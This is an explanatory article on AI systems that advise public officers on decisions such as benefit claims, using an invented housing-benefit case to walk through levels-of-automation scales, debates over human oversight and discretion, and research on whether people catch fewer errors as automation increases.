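# AI as co-pilot in public administration: officers who review AI recommendations, and the research on levels of automation

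## What does it mean for AI to be an officer's co-pilot?

An AI co-pilot in public administration is a system that advises on an official decision, such as whether to pay a benefit or grant a permit. A public employee, the officer, reviews the advice, makes the decision and answers for the result. Public bodies have tried such systems for benefit claims, asylum interviews, job placement and procurement checks. Engineers and psychologists began the relevant research before these systems existed. For about fifty years they have studied how pilots and plant operators work with automatic equipment, and many of their findings are about people whose job is to check a machine.

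### An invented case

A retired bus driver applies to the local council for housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of people on low incomes. The council's AI system reads the application form, an identity document, a pension letter, the tenancy agreement and six months of bank statements. *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World*, by the US nonprofit Code for America, lists pay stubs, IDs, tax forms, leases and utility bills among the papers that staff usually go through by hand. The system finds in the bank statements that the applicant receives £200 each month from the same private account. The form lists only the pension as income, and the system recommends refusal.

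The officer opening the case sees a half-page summary, the recommendation "refuse: undeclared income", a confidence figure of 87% and two highlighted lines from a bank statement. She has 30 claims to decide in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or 15 minutes for each. In that time she can confirm the deposits exist, compare them with the form and perhaps phone the claimant once. She cannot write to the sender of the money and wait for a reply, and she is unlikely to reread every page for facts the summary left out.

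The £200 comes from the claimant's son, who is repaying a loan, and the scheme's rules do not count loan repayments as income. The claimant explained this in a note on page four of the form, which the summary omits. If the officer accepts the recommendation, the claimant loses help with the rent, may fall into arrears, and has a record of hiding income until an appeal corrects it. If the £200 had been wages, an officer who approved the claim without checking it would have paid public money to someone with no right to it, and the council might later have demanded it back.

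In a real case of this sort in Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to select housing-benefit claims for review rather than refusal. In the pilot, two of every three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. After the algorithm had been in use for three years, the campaign group Big Brother Watch judged in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that it was underperforming, and estimated that pointless checks had cost about £4.4 million.

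### In, on and out of the loop

The council in the example follows the co-pilot model, in which the AI advises and the officer decides. No refusal goes out until she acts, so she is "in the loop". If the system issued refusals itself while an officer watched the results on a dashboard and could stop or reverse any of them, that officer would be "on the loop", and the system would decide most claims without anyone reading them. If the system decided every claim and officials looked at one only when the claimant appealed, people would be "out of the loop". This would be full automation. Researchers also use finer scales, including one with ten levels.

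In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) advise agencies to write down which of these roles a human has, and to choose the role based on the decision's stakes, its ethical implications and how easily it can be reversed. They point to two Swedish municipalities where software runs routine eligibility checks on social assistance applications and generates suggested decisions. Caseworkers validate the output, step in where a case needs judgment, and make the final decision.

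An officer can be part of the process without deciding the outcome. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, ties oversight of benefits AI to "actual power to intercede" in the system's operations and decisions. By that standard, an officer who needs a manager's permission to depart from the recommendation, or who has no time to open the file, is only nominally in the loop.

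### Scores, recommended decisions and generated text

Officers receive advice in three forms, and each can mislead in a different way. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely something is, such as an error in a claim or a long spell of unemployment. The officer still has to decide what to do about it. Danish job centres have given caseworkers scores for the risk of long-term unemployment, and Goldsmith and Yang describe caseworkers who consulted them during counselling sessions and discussed borderline cases with colleagues. Some of these caseworkers noticed that the scores drew attention towards "easier" clients. Chichet, in *AI in UK Public Services*, makes a related point about a DWP model that targets checks on applications for urgent support. Officials still decide whether to pay, but the score has already influenced which applications they examine, delay or treat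 as routine.

A recommended decision goes further and specifies the outcome. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, describes a tool that Nevada has been developing for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. It transcribes the hearing, summarises the evidence and writes an analysis of whether the state should approve, deny or modify the claim. A staff member then approves or overrides the result. Because the tool also retrieves laws that the reviewer may not know, one Nevada official called it "somewhat of a training tool as well". But a reviewer who learns the law from the tool is badly placed to catch its legal mistakes.

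Generated text includes summaries, answers to questions and draft interview questions. It comes from large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A nonprofit in Los Angeles built a chatbot that answers case managers' questions about benefit rules, including those in the 417-page handbook for the county's general relief program, and links to the original sources. In Britain, the Home Office has adopted a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts. Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month* quotes the responsible minister, Alex Norris: "AI technology does not make decisions on Asylum applications".

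Critics accept that description but dispute what follows from it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, argues that such tools determine what information the decision-maker sees, and that a human signature at the end does not address this. It cites the pilot evaluations, in which 9% of the summaries were too flawed to use and 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the output. Those figures do not show how many asylum decisions went wrong, because caseworkers may have spotted the flaws. The housing-benefit case still supports the argument. The officer gets all three forms of advice at once, and the summary causes the harm even though it recommends nothing. A draft question for the claimant ("Who sends you £200 a month?") would probably have saved the claim.

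### From the cockpit to the office

In a two-pilot airline crew, the "pilot flying" controls the aircraft's path at a given moment. The other pilot, once called the "pilot not flying", is now called the "pilot monitoring". The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *AC 120-71A* (2003) explains that the older name was inadequate because accident data, studies of crews and pilots' own experience all showed how much depended on that person as a monitor. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the role as watching the aircraft and its systems, calling out deviations from the intended path and intervening if necessary. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), adds cross-checking for errors and supporting decisions.

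Software companies adopted the word "co-pilot" in stages. *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025) traces AI copilots from aviation, where designers wanted an automated assistant to help pilots with complex decisions and reduce their mental load, to programming. In June 2021 GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, launched GitHub Copilot, which suggested whole lines or entire functions as a programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). Microsoft (2023) brought the name to office work with Microsoft 365 Copilot, built into Word, Excel and Outlook. The company told users that they were always in control and would decide "what to keep, modify or discard". It also said that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong". Such errors are easier to accept in the first draft of a letter than in an officer's finding that someone did not declare income.

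The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial of Copilot with 20,000 government employees in the last three months of 2024. Stein's *Hi, how can I help?* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the London borough of Lewisham had rolled out Copilot to its staff without a published AI policy or scrutiny from councillors. A civil servant who uses Copilot to tidy up minutes is not working under the co-pilot model, because no decision about anyone depends on the output. A council could also adopt the co-pilot model with software that nobody calls a copilot.

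*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) finds vendors rebranding their products as "agents", and one supplier of business software advertises a step from "just AI copilot" to "AI orchestrator". The design is changing along with the label. A typical copilot works visibly inside an existing program, so the user can keep or refine each result, whereas some newer products plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

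The co-pilot metaphor implies that the AI is subordinate to the human. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz (2023) write that the human directs the AI, makes the critical decisions and bears ultimate responsibility. But the division of labour in an office is usually the reverse of that in a cockpit, where the second pilot cross-checks the pilot who is flying. In the housing office, the AI does the reading and proposes the outcome, and the officer cross-checks its work, though she has the final authority.

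The AI could instead check the officer's work. Sellen and Horvitz suggest that designers consider this arrangement, which spelling checkers already use. They recall that when autopilots arrived, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor the pilots rather than the reverse. The officer would read the claim and form a view before the system pointed out the deposits she had overlooked. But the council would then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

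### Discretion

Discretion is the room that rules leave an officer to judge the individual case. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis described it in 1969 as a public officer's freedom to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing, within the limits of the officer's authority. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) applied the idea to frontline staff, arguing that rules are often ambiguous, complex or contradictory, so the staff who apply them also shape policy in practice. The housing officer does this when she decides whether £200 from a son counts as income, whether a blank box looks like fraud or a slip, and whether the claim deserves a telephone call. But Goldsmith and Yang note that the more officers tailor decisions to circumstances, the less uniform those decisions become and the harder they are to audit.

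### The case for the model

Advocates of the model want to combine this judgment with the machine's speed. Their case rests partly on accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it. A claimant can ask an officer for reasons, and a tribunal can test those reasons. Sellen and Horvitz acknowledge that human control does not always produce better outcomes, since machines can be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. They defend it because it makes clear who must answer for the result. The Roosevelt Institute sees a danger in this and cites the scholar Ben Green, who argues that policies built on human oversight shift responsibility onto workers and away from the companies that make the technology and the institutions that deploy it.

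Statutes commonly give public bodies and their officials the power to refuse a benefit. An AI recommendation has no legal force until someone with that power adopts it.

Another argument for the officer's role is knowledge of context. Bostian, who works for the government contractor Maximus, writes that AI can highlight discrepancies but cannot assess intent, weigh circumstances or tell when discretion is appropriate. Maximus has a commercial interest in this division of labour, and "cannot" is too strong, since a current language model could well understand the note about the loan if the system used one. The argument holds better for facts that are not in the file, such as what the claimant says when the officer phones.

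Two officers may treat the same £200 differently. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, a chapter on behavioural research in public administration, says that AI can reduce such unjustified variation, or "noise". *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a trial that a generative tool may reduce the variation between benefits adjudicators. But the value of this consistency depends on the quality of the AI's advice, because a system that omits notes on page four will omit them from every claim.

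The Home Office said in a press release, reproduced by the British immigration-law site EIN, that its asylum tools could save up to an hour per case "without compromising on the quality of human decisions". Such savings are attractive when staff are short, and the Roosevelt Institute reports that in states such as Hawaii one public-sector job in four was vacant. But caseworkers would have spent some of that hour reading the transcript, which is how they find out that a summary is wrong.

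Goldsmith and Yang use the term "accountable discretion" to combine several of these arguments, meaning flexible judgment under transparency and ethical control. Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, gives an example in Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*. A health inspector finds mozzarella out of the refrigerator in a Queens pizzeria, sees from the records that the kitchen is otherwise clean, and gives a warning instead of a fine. The system logs the choice. If one inspector issues warnings at twice the rate of colleagues in similar neighbourhoods, the supervisor can ask why.

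On this view, discretion and accountability can grow together, whereas older theory expected one to shrink as the other grew. Goldsmith and Yang's paper is conceptual, and they call for empirical tests. One of their own cases gives some reason to doubt the view. Officers of Brazil's environmental police said dashboards had led them to set patrol priorities by what the system could measure and to rely less on their own judgment of the situation. Goldsmith also warns of managers who "rubber-stamp whatever the algorithm suggests".

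### Overreliance and underreliance

Rubber-stamping is one of two ways review can fail. Reliance means acting on the system's advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, as the housing officer does if she refuses the retired driver's claim. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as she would do if the £200 were wages and she dismissed the warning because the system had raised too many false alarms that week.

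People sometimes defer too much to AI recommendations and sometimes disregard them. The OECD chapter describes a European study of hiring in which participants were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, so human oversight alone did not lead to fair outcomes. Goldsmith and Yang link resistance and selective disregard to systems that staff cannot interpret. Inspectors in the Spanish region of Valencia, for instance, had trouble following the logic of a tool that warns of irregularities in public procurement.

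Getting officers to accept fewer wrong recommendations can also lead them to reject more right ones. Suppose the council's system makes 100 recommendations to pay or refuse, and 10 are wrong. An officer who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes, all from overreliance. After being told to be more critical, she overrides 10 recommendations but chooses them no better than chance. On average, she catches one wrong recommendation and rejects nine right ones. She also still accepts nine wrong ones, so she now makes 18 mistakes. A colleague who overrides exactly the 10 wrong recommendations makes none. The override rate, which is the share of recommendations an officer does not follow, is 10% for both.

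## How do levels of automation describe what the AI does?

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does, from none of it to all of it without telling the human. Levels help distinguish uses of AI that are described in the same way. Two councils can both say that AI "supports" their benefit decisions when one uses it to add up bank deposits and the other lets it draft every refusal. The best-known scale comes from research on undersea vehicles in the 1970s. Before that, designers mostly compared people with machines, one ability at a time.

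### Fitts's lists

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, which included two short lists of what humans and machines did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all 11 entries. Humans appeared to be better at:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
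- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule
- exercising judgment

Machines appeared to be better at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- doing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation
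- doing many things at once

A designer who follows the lists literally gives each task to whichever side does it better. Engineers nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In the housing office, the machine would total the deposits and apply the income limit, and the officer would judge whether £200 from a son counts as income. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used way of dividing tasks.

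The report compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Machines now outperform people at several things it listed as human strengths. Software can find patterns in six months of bank statements, and recall the rules that apply to them, faster than any officer. Of the human strengths on the list, judgment is the one that defenders of the officer's role still cite most.

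The lists also assign each task entirely to either the person or the machine. When an AI system recommends a refusal and an officer reviews it, both contribute to the same decision, and a designer has to choose how to divide it between them.

### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a remote operator controls the arms and sensors of an underwater vehicle. Nobody could then build a robot to do such work alone, so the practical problem was how much to leave to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, which differ in how much they leave to the computer. The table below follows the shorter wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000).

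| Level | What the computer does | Is it advice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action | No |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Yes |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few | Yes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Yes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Yes, but the computer also acts |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to object, then acts | No |
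| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human | No |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if the human asks | No |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it decides to | No |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | No |

The co-pilot model covers levels 2 to 5, because nothing happens to the claimant until the officer acts. At level 6 the computer's choice takes effect unless someone stops it, which puts the officer "on the loop".

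Levels 4, 5 and 6 require different actions from the officer, though they might differ by only one button on her screen. If the system recommends refusing a retired driver's claim, at level 4 she writes the refusal letter and gives the reasons herself. At level 5 the system prepares the letter and sends it when she clicks to approve. At level 6 the system sends it at five o'clock unless she clicks "stop".

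Levels 5 and 6 differ most when the officer never opens the file. At levels 4 and 5 the claimant waits, but at level 6 he loses the benefit. If the officer can handle 30 claims a day and 40 arrive, a level 5 system builds up a backlog of ten claims a day, which her manager can see and the claimants will complain about. A level 6 system has no backlog because it sends out those ten decisions a day without anyone having read them, while the council's records show that an officer had the chance to object to each one.

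### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mainly cover choosing an action and carrying it out, and they leave out most of what happens before a recommendation appears. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a high level of automation at some stages and a low level at others.

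In the housing case, information gathering is highly automated, because the system reads every document and the officer normally sees only the summary. Analysis is also highly automated, because the system flags the deposits and concludes that they are undeclared income. At the third stage, the system suggests one option, which is level 4. At the fourth stage, automation is low if the officer still has to write and send the letter after clicking "accept", and much higher if the button sends it for her.

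This breakdown shows that the error occurred before the recommendation, when the summary left out the claimant's note about the loan. The recommendation to refuse follows sensibly from the summary, so an officer who checks only the third stage by comparing the two will not find the error.

Two products labelled "decision support" can automate almost opposite parts of an officer's work. The council might, for example, consider two simpler tools. A reading tool summarizes the documents but makes no recommendation. With a rules tool, the officer still reads the documents and types in the income and rent, and the tool applies the scheme's rules and recommends payment or refusal.

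| Stage | Council's present system | Reading tool | Rules tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: reads every document | High: reads every document | Low: the officer reads the file and types in the figures |
| Analysing it | High: summarises and flags deposits | High: summarises and flags deposits | Low: the officer decides what counts as income |
| Choosing an action | Medium: recommends one outcome | None: the officer chooses unaided | Medium: recommends one outcome |
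| Carrying it out | Depends on the "accept" button | None | None |

On the ten-level scale, the rules tool is at level 4 and the reading tool, which proposes no decision, is at level 1. A manager who wanted to keep officers in charge might well pick the reading tool for that reason, but it can miss the note on page four. With the rules tool, the officer reads the form herself, and her typical mistake would be different, such as entering the £200 as wages, so that the tool calculates correctly from a wrong figure.

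### Choosing a level

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. A designer first picks the stages to automate and a provisional level for each. The main test is then how these choices affect the person's performance: whether the workload is bearable, whether the person still knows what is going on, and whether their checking becomes lax or their skills fade. If the design passes, the designer then assesses how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. If the design fails either test, the designer changes the levels and starts again.

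The council might begin with a high level of automation for reading and analysis and level 4 for the decision. When it applied the main test, it would find that the officer no longer knows what is in the file. It could then lower the level of automation for analysis, for example by having the system show every passage the claimant wrote in his own words and leaving the officer to interpret them. The council would also need to consider reliability. If 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong, then at level 6 every wrong recommendation that the officer misreads as correct or never reads would become a decision.

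The harm from errors may also justify different levels for different outcomes. The council can try to recover a wrongful payment, so it might let the system pay the simplest claims at level 5, after a single click from the officer, and keep refusals at level 4, where the officer has to write her own reasons. This argument has limits, because the claimant may have spent the money by the time the council asks for it back.

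The procedure puts the right considerations in order, but the designer still needs to know how a given level of automation affects the people who work with it. In an office that handles benefit claims, the designer can often only guess at this until someone runs a trial.

### Menus, approvals and vetoes

In 1999 Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who study how people work with automation, published another ten-level scale. They divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. For each level they stated whether the human, the computer or both did each part. At the "decision support" level, the computer lists options, the human can choose one or add another, and the computer carries out the choice. In a "rigid system", only the computer generates options, and the human has to pick from its list.

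This distinction matters for discretion. A screen that offers the housing officer only "pay" and "refuse" is a rigid system. If she suspects that the £200 is a loan repayment, she needs an "ask the claimant" option, which the menu lacks. Sheridan and Verplank's scale would put this menu at level 2 or 3, below a system that suggests one outcome, even though she has more discretion with a single suggestion that she is free to ignore.

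Lawyers and managers have also wanted a scale they could use without engineering training. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, proposed five levels of automation:

1. The machine offers options and the human decides.
2. It acts after the human approves.
3. It acts unless the human vetoes the action.
4. It acts and then informs the human.
5. It acts without informing anyone.

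They added a separate five-level scale for what they call technical autonomy, which describes how far people can predict and trace what the machine does. Systems at the first level, such as a simple calculator, always give the same output for the same input, and anyone can follow how they work. Second-level systems are still predictable but opaque. Third-level systems can vary in their output, fourth-level systems also learn from experience, and fifth-level systems also draw on outside data or other systems.

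The two scales are useful together because a system can be high on one and low on the other. A program that applies a fixed income limit and sends out refusals by itself has maximum automation and minimum autonomy, and a tribunal can reconstruct each of the program's decisions exactly. A language model that only advises has low automation but more autonomy. It may word a summary of the same file differently from one day to the next, and the officer may be unable to explain why it left out a particular page.

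The autonomy scale assumes that systems gain these features in a fixed order, but current systems do not always do so. A language model that searches the web but does not learn from the claims it handles is open to outside data without being adaptable, so it fits none of the five levels. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that treating each feature as either present or absent is a simplification.

Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, applied the levels of automation to policy decisions and matched each level with the errors of judgment it seems likely to encourage. When a machine offers options, people may give too much weight to the first one, so he suggests offering a wide range. When it waits for approval, they may defer to it, so he recommends training on its limits and an independent check. When it acts unless vetoed, they may prefer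 to do nothing to avoid blame for a bad choice, so he would require them to actively confirm critical decisions. This in effect moves the system down a level, to waiting for approval. For the upper levels, he proposes reviews after the event and simulation exercises, so that officials can still step in during a crisis.

These pairings are hypotheses. Van Rooy collected no new data, and his scenarios, such as a system that sets interest rates on its own, are mostly imaginary. He also links undue weight on the first option to level 1 in one passage and to level 2 in another.

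He places two scandals at the top level, full automation: Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded welfare repayments, and the Dutch childcare benefit affair, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch case fits poorly because officials reviewed by hand the applications that the authority's risk model selected, so people were involved at the decision stage. Classifying the affair as full automation could suggest that adding an official would have prevented it.

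### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. The housing examples in the table are invented.

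| Level | The user's role | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The officer reads the claim and asks the agent to total the deposits |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks | The agent reads the bank statements while the officer reads the form |
| 3 | Consultant: gives knowledge and preferences to an agent that leads | The agent works through the claim and asks the officer whether a son's payments count as income |
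| 4 | Approver: deals only with obstacles and consequential actions | The agent prepares the refusal and asks the officer to sign |
| 5 | Observer: can watch, or switch everything off | The agent issues decisions while the officer reads its activity log |

Feng and colleagues say that the "copilot" metaphor suits level 1, where the user does the planning and the agent stays in the background until needed. The housing officer, by contrast, accepts or rejects a conclusion the system has already reached, which makes the officer an approver at level 4.

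The gap matters because Feng and colleagues recommend these levels for different work. They consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes tasks that need expertise, where a lack of human involvement could raise legal problems. They recommend level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes choices, and list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its unsolved problems. Refusing someone housing benefit is a high-stakes decision of the kind suited to level 1, but a council with a backlog has a strong incentive to handle it at level 4.

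They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. A council that buys a better model therefore does not have to give it more autonomy, because the same model could fit any of the five rows in the table.

Feng and colleagues propose using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The tester runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds human involvement in steps, beginning with simple approvals, until the agent passes a chosen success rate. The least involvement that achieves this determines the level. An independent body could issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or setting. For a public body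 the test is incomplete, because it only measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. A council may want an officer involved even when the agent needs no help, so that the claimant has someone to question.

The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes two scales that use "consultant" differently. In the scale Morris and colleagues published in 2023, the consultant is the AI, which does substantial work but only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the initiative. A contract that specified "consultant level" could therefore refer to either arrangement.

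### Scales in official use

Levels of automation have influenced rules most in driving. The engineering body SAE grades cars from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites this scale as proof that levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. The framework adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for AI agents and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

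Some public bodies have their own scales. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, publishes one for work shared between people and machines. Its upper levels run from "human as primary" through "machine as primary" and "human supervisor" to "machine only".

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making also uses levels, but its four levels grade how seriously a decision affects people. The level determines the human's role, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. This reverses the usual order, in which an agency buys a tool and then works out what its staff will do. The directive does not specify how much of the reading and analysis the tool does before that person sees the case.

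Under an FAA design standard, designers should automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, awareness of the situation or performance of the task. This condition can be applied without a scale of automation levels. The council's half-page summary would probably fail it, since the summary saves time by reducing how much of the file the officer reads.

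### Objections to levels

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a single scale from human control to full automation wrongly implies that more automation must mean less control. He proposes two separate axes and argues that good designs can score high on both. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated and let surgeons make more precise cuts. Designs can also be too automated, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, which had an automatic flight-control system that the manual did not describe and that Boeing had not trained pilots to override.

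Shneiderman cites others who have doubted the levels. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

His two axes suggest a better screen for the housing officer, one that would give her far more control over the result while the software did as much work as before. She could click on the £200 to see the original bank statement, search the form for any mention of the son, and change the entry from "income" to "loan repayment", and the system would recalculate the claim.

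Some decisions still involve a trade-off between automation and human control. At level 5, a refusal letter is sent only if the officer approves it. Moving to level 6, where it is sent unless she vetoes it in time, takes away some of her control, and no screen design can restore it. Shneiderman is also harsh on the four-stage model when he writes that its underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues make human performance their main test, and a designer who applies it may well choose less automation.

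Another objection is that real work does not divide into stages. The housing officer starts to analyse information while she is still gathering it. She notices the deposit, wonders whether it is income, goes back to the form, phones the claimant and learns something that changes what she is looking for. Generative AI blurs the stages further, because producing a summary involves gathering and analysing information at the same time. Leaving out the note on page four, for example, already involved a judgment about what mattered.

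The stages are a simplification, but the council can still use them as a checklist. For each stage, it can ask what the system did, whether the officer can see it and whether she can change it. These questions apply even if she moves through the stages in a loop.

The deepest objection to levels is that they describe the machine, when the result depends on how people and machine work together. De Winter and Dodou trace this objection through decades of criticism of the Fitts list. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two of the sharpest critics, attack what researchers call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. They argue that using a computer's strengths creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They want designers to work out how to make automation a good "team player" instead of asking who does what.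 Shneiderman also dislikes levels but rejects this remedy, because he thinks computers are tools and should not count as teammates.

De Winter and Dodou defend the simpler approach, the Fitts list. Many of the detailed models that critics prefer apply to narrow cases, and researchers have tested many of them only in the laboratory. The Fitts list captures what they see as the main regularity of automation, that people automate a task when a machine does it better. This explains why councils buy software to read bank statements, but it is less help to a council deciding what its officers should do once it has the software. De Winter and Dodou themselves regard the list as a theory that explains such choices rather than a guide to making them.

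Parasuraman and colleagues accepted part of the criticism from the start, writing that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. Feng and colleagues go a little further by naming levels after the user's role. But a level still describes only what the design allows. Two officers can use the same level 4 system, one with 15 minutes for each claim and the other with two. Formally, both decide every case. The officer with two minutes may stop only the recommendations that look obviously wrong and let the rest through, which in practice is close to level 6.

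## Do people catch fewer errors when the machine does more?

Many researchers expect people to catch fewer errors when the machine does more. They predict that as a machine takes over more of a task, people will perform better and find the work easier while the machine works properly, but will cope worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

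In the housing office, the hypothesis predicts that an officer who receives a recommendation will decide more claims correctly, and with less effort, as long as the recommendations are right. It also predicts that if the system wrongly recommends refusing the retired driver's claim, the officer will be less likely to recognize that the claim should be approved than a colleague who sees only the evidence.

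The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness, their knowledge of the current state of the work and of the machine. A pilot flying by hand knows the aircraft's height because she is controlling it, but with the autopilot on she has to remember to check it. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings both greater benefits and greater problems. The presentation also describes some failures as "black swans", events so rare that nobody is prepared for them.

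### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They looked for experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. The tasks included flying, air traffic control and running industrial plants.

To compare such different machines, the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment. A system ranked higher if it did more at the same stage of the task, automated a later stage, or both. Unaided work ranked zero. They had no way to rank a system that did much of the analysis against one that did a little of the deciding, such as the council's two simpler tools, one that summarises documents and one that applies the scheme's rules. None of the 18 experiments contained such a pair.

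They then used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking for automation matched the ranking for each outcome. Tau runs from +1, when more automation always goes with a higher score, to −1, when it always goes with a lower one. For example, an experiment that compares unaided work, a summary and a recommendation has three pairs of options. If the more automated option scores higher in two pairs and lower in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

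| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The individual experiments agreed less, especially on workload and awareness. Two found workload rose steeply with automation, and two found awareness improved. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the analysis uses only ranks and statistical significance. A tau of −0.34 therefore gives the direction of the pattern and some idea of its consistency, but not how many more mistakes people made.

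A "breakdown" in the table means the automation stopped working and the person had to do the task by hand. The housing officer's problem is different, because the system keeps running and gives her a wrong recommendation. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as one of several measures of lost situation awareness, and the pattern for those measures was weaker than for breakdowns.

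In the meta-analysis, each added degree of automation seemed to bring some extra risk. The results therefore did not support earlier work suggesting that medium levels might be best, or some designers' hope for a level up to which the benefits grew but the risks did not.

### From evidence to recommendation

The risk did not seem to grow evenly. Six of the experiments compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also helped to choose the action. In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, the latter far worse than in the full set. However, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is based on very little data.

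Onnasch and colleagues explained the pattern by the "generation effect", the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. Someone who has to choose an action must first understand the situation, and still has that understanding when the machine fails. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious concern.

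The council could easily use the same software to build a screen on either side of this boundary. One screen shows only the £200 deposits beside the rule on income. To reach a decision, the officer has to ask what the money is for, which may mean checking the form or making a phone call. The other screen adds "refuse: undeclared income", so she starts with a finished answer and has to decide whether she has a reason to disagree with it.

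Even the first screen would not protect the retired driver if the officer never opened the form.

### Pilots in icing

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, and the two cases can call for nearly opposite responses. An aid that identifies where the ice is could therefore be very useful to a pilot, or dangerous if it is wrong.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two versions of such an aid with 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which showed them what to do. Across each pilot's flights, the experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

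Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots with no aid when the aid was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate aid hurt performance particularly badly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

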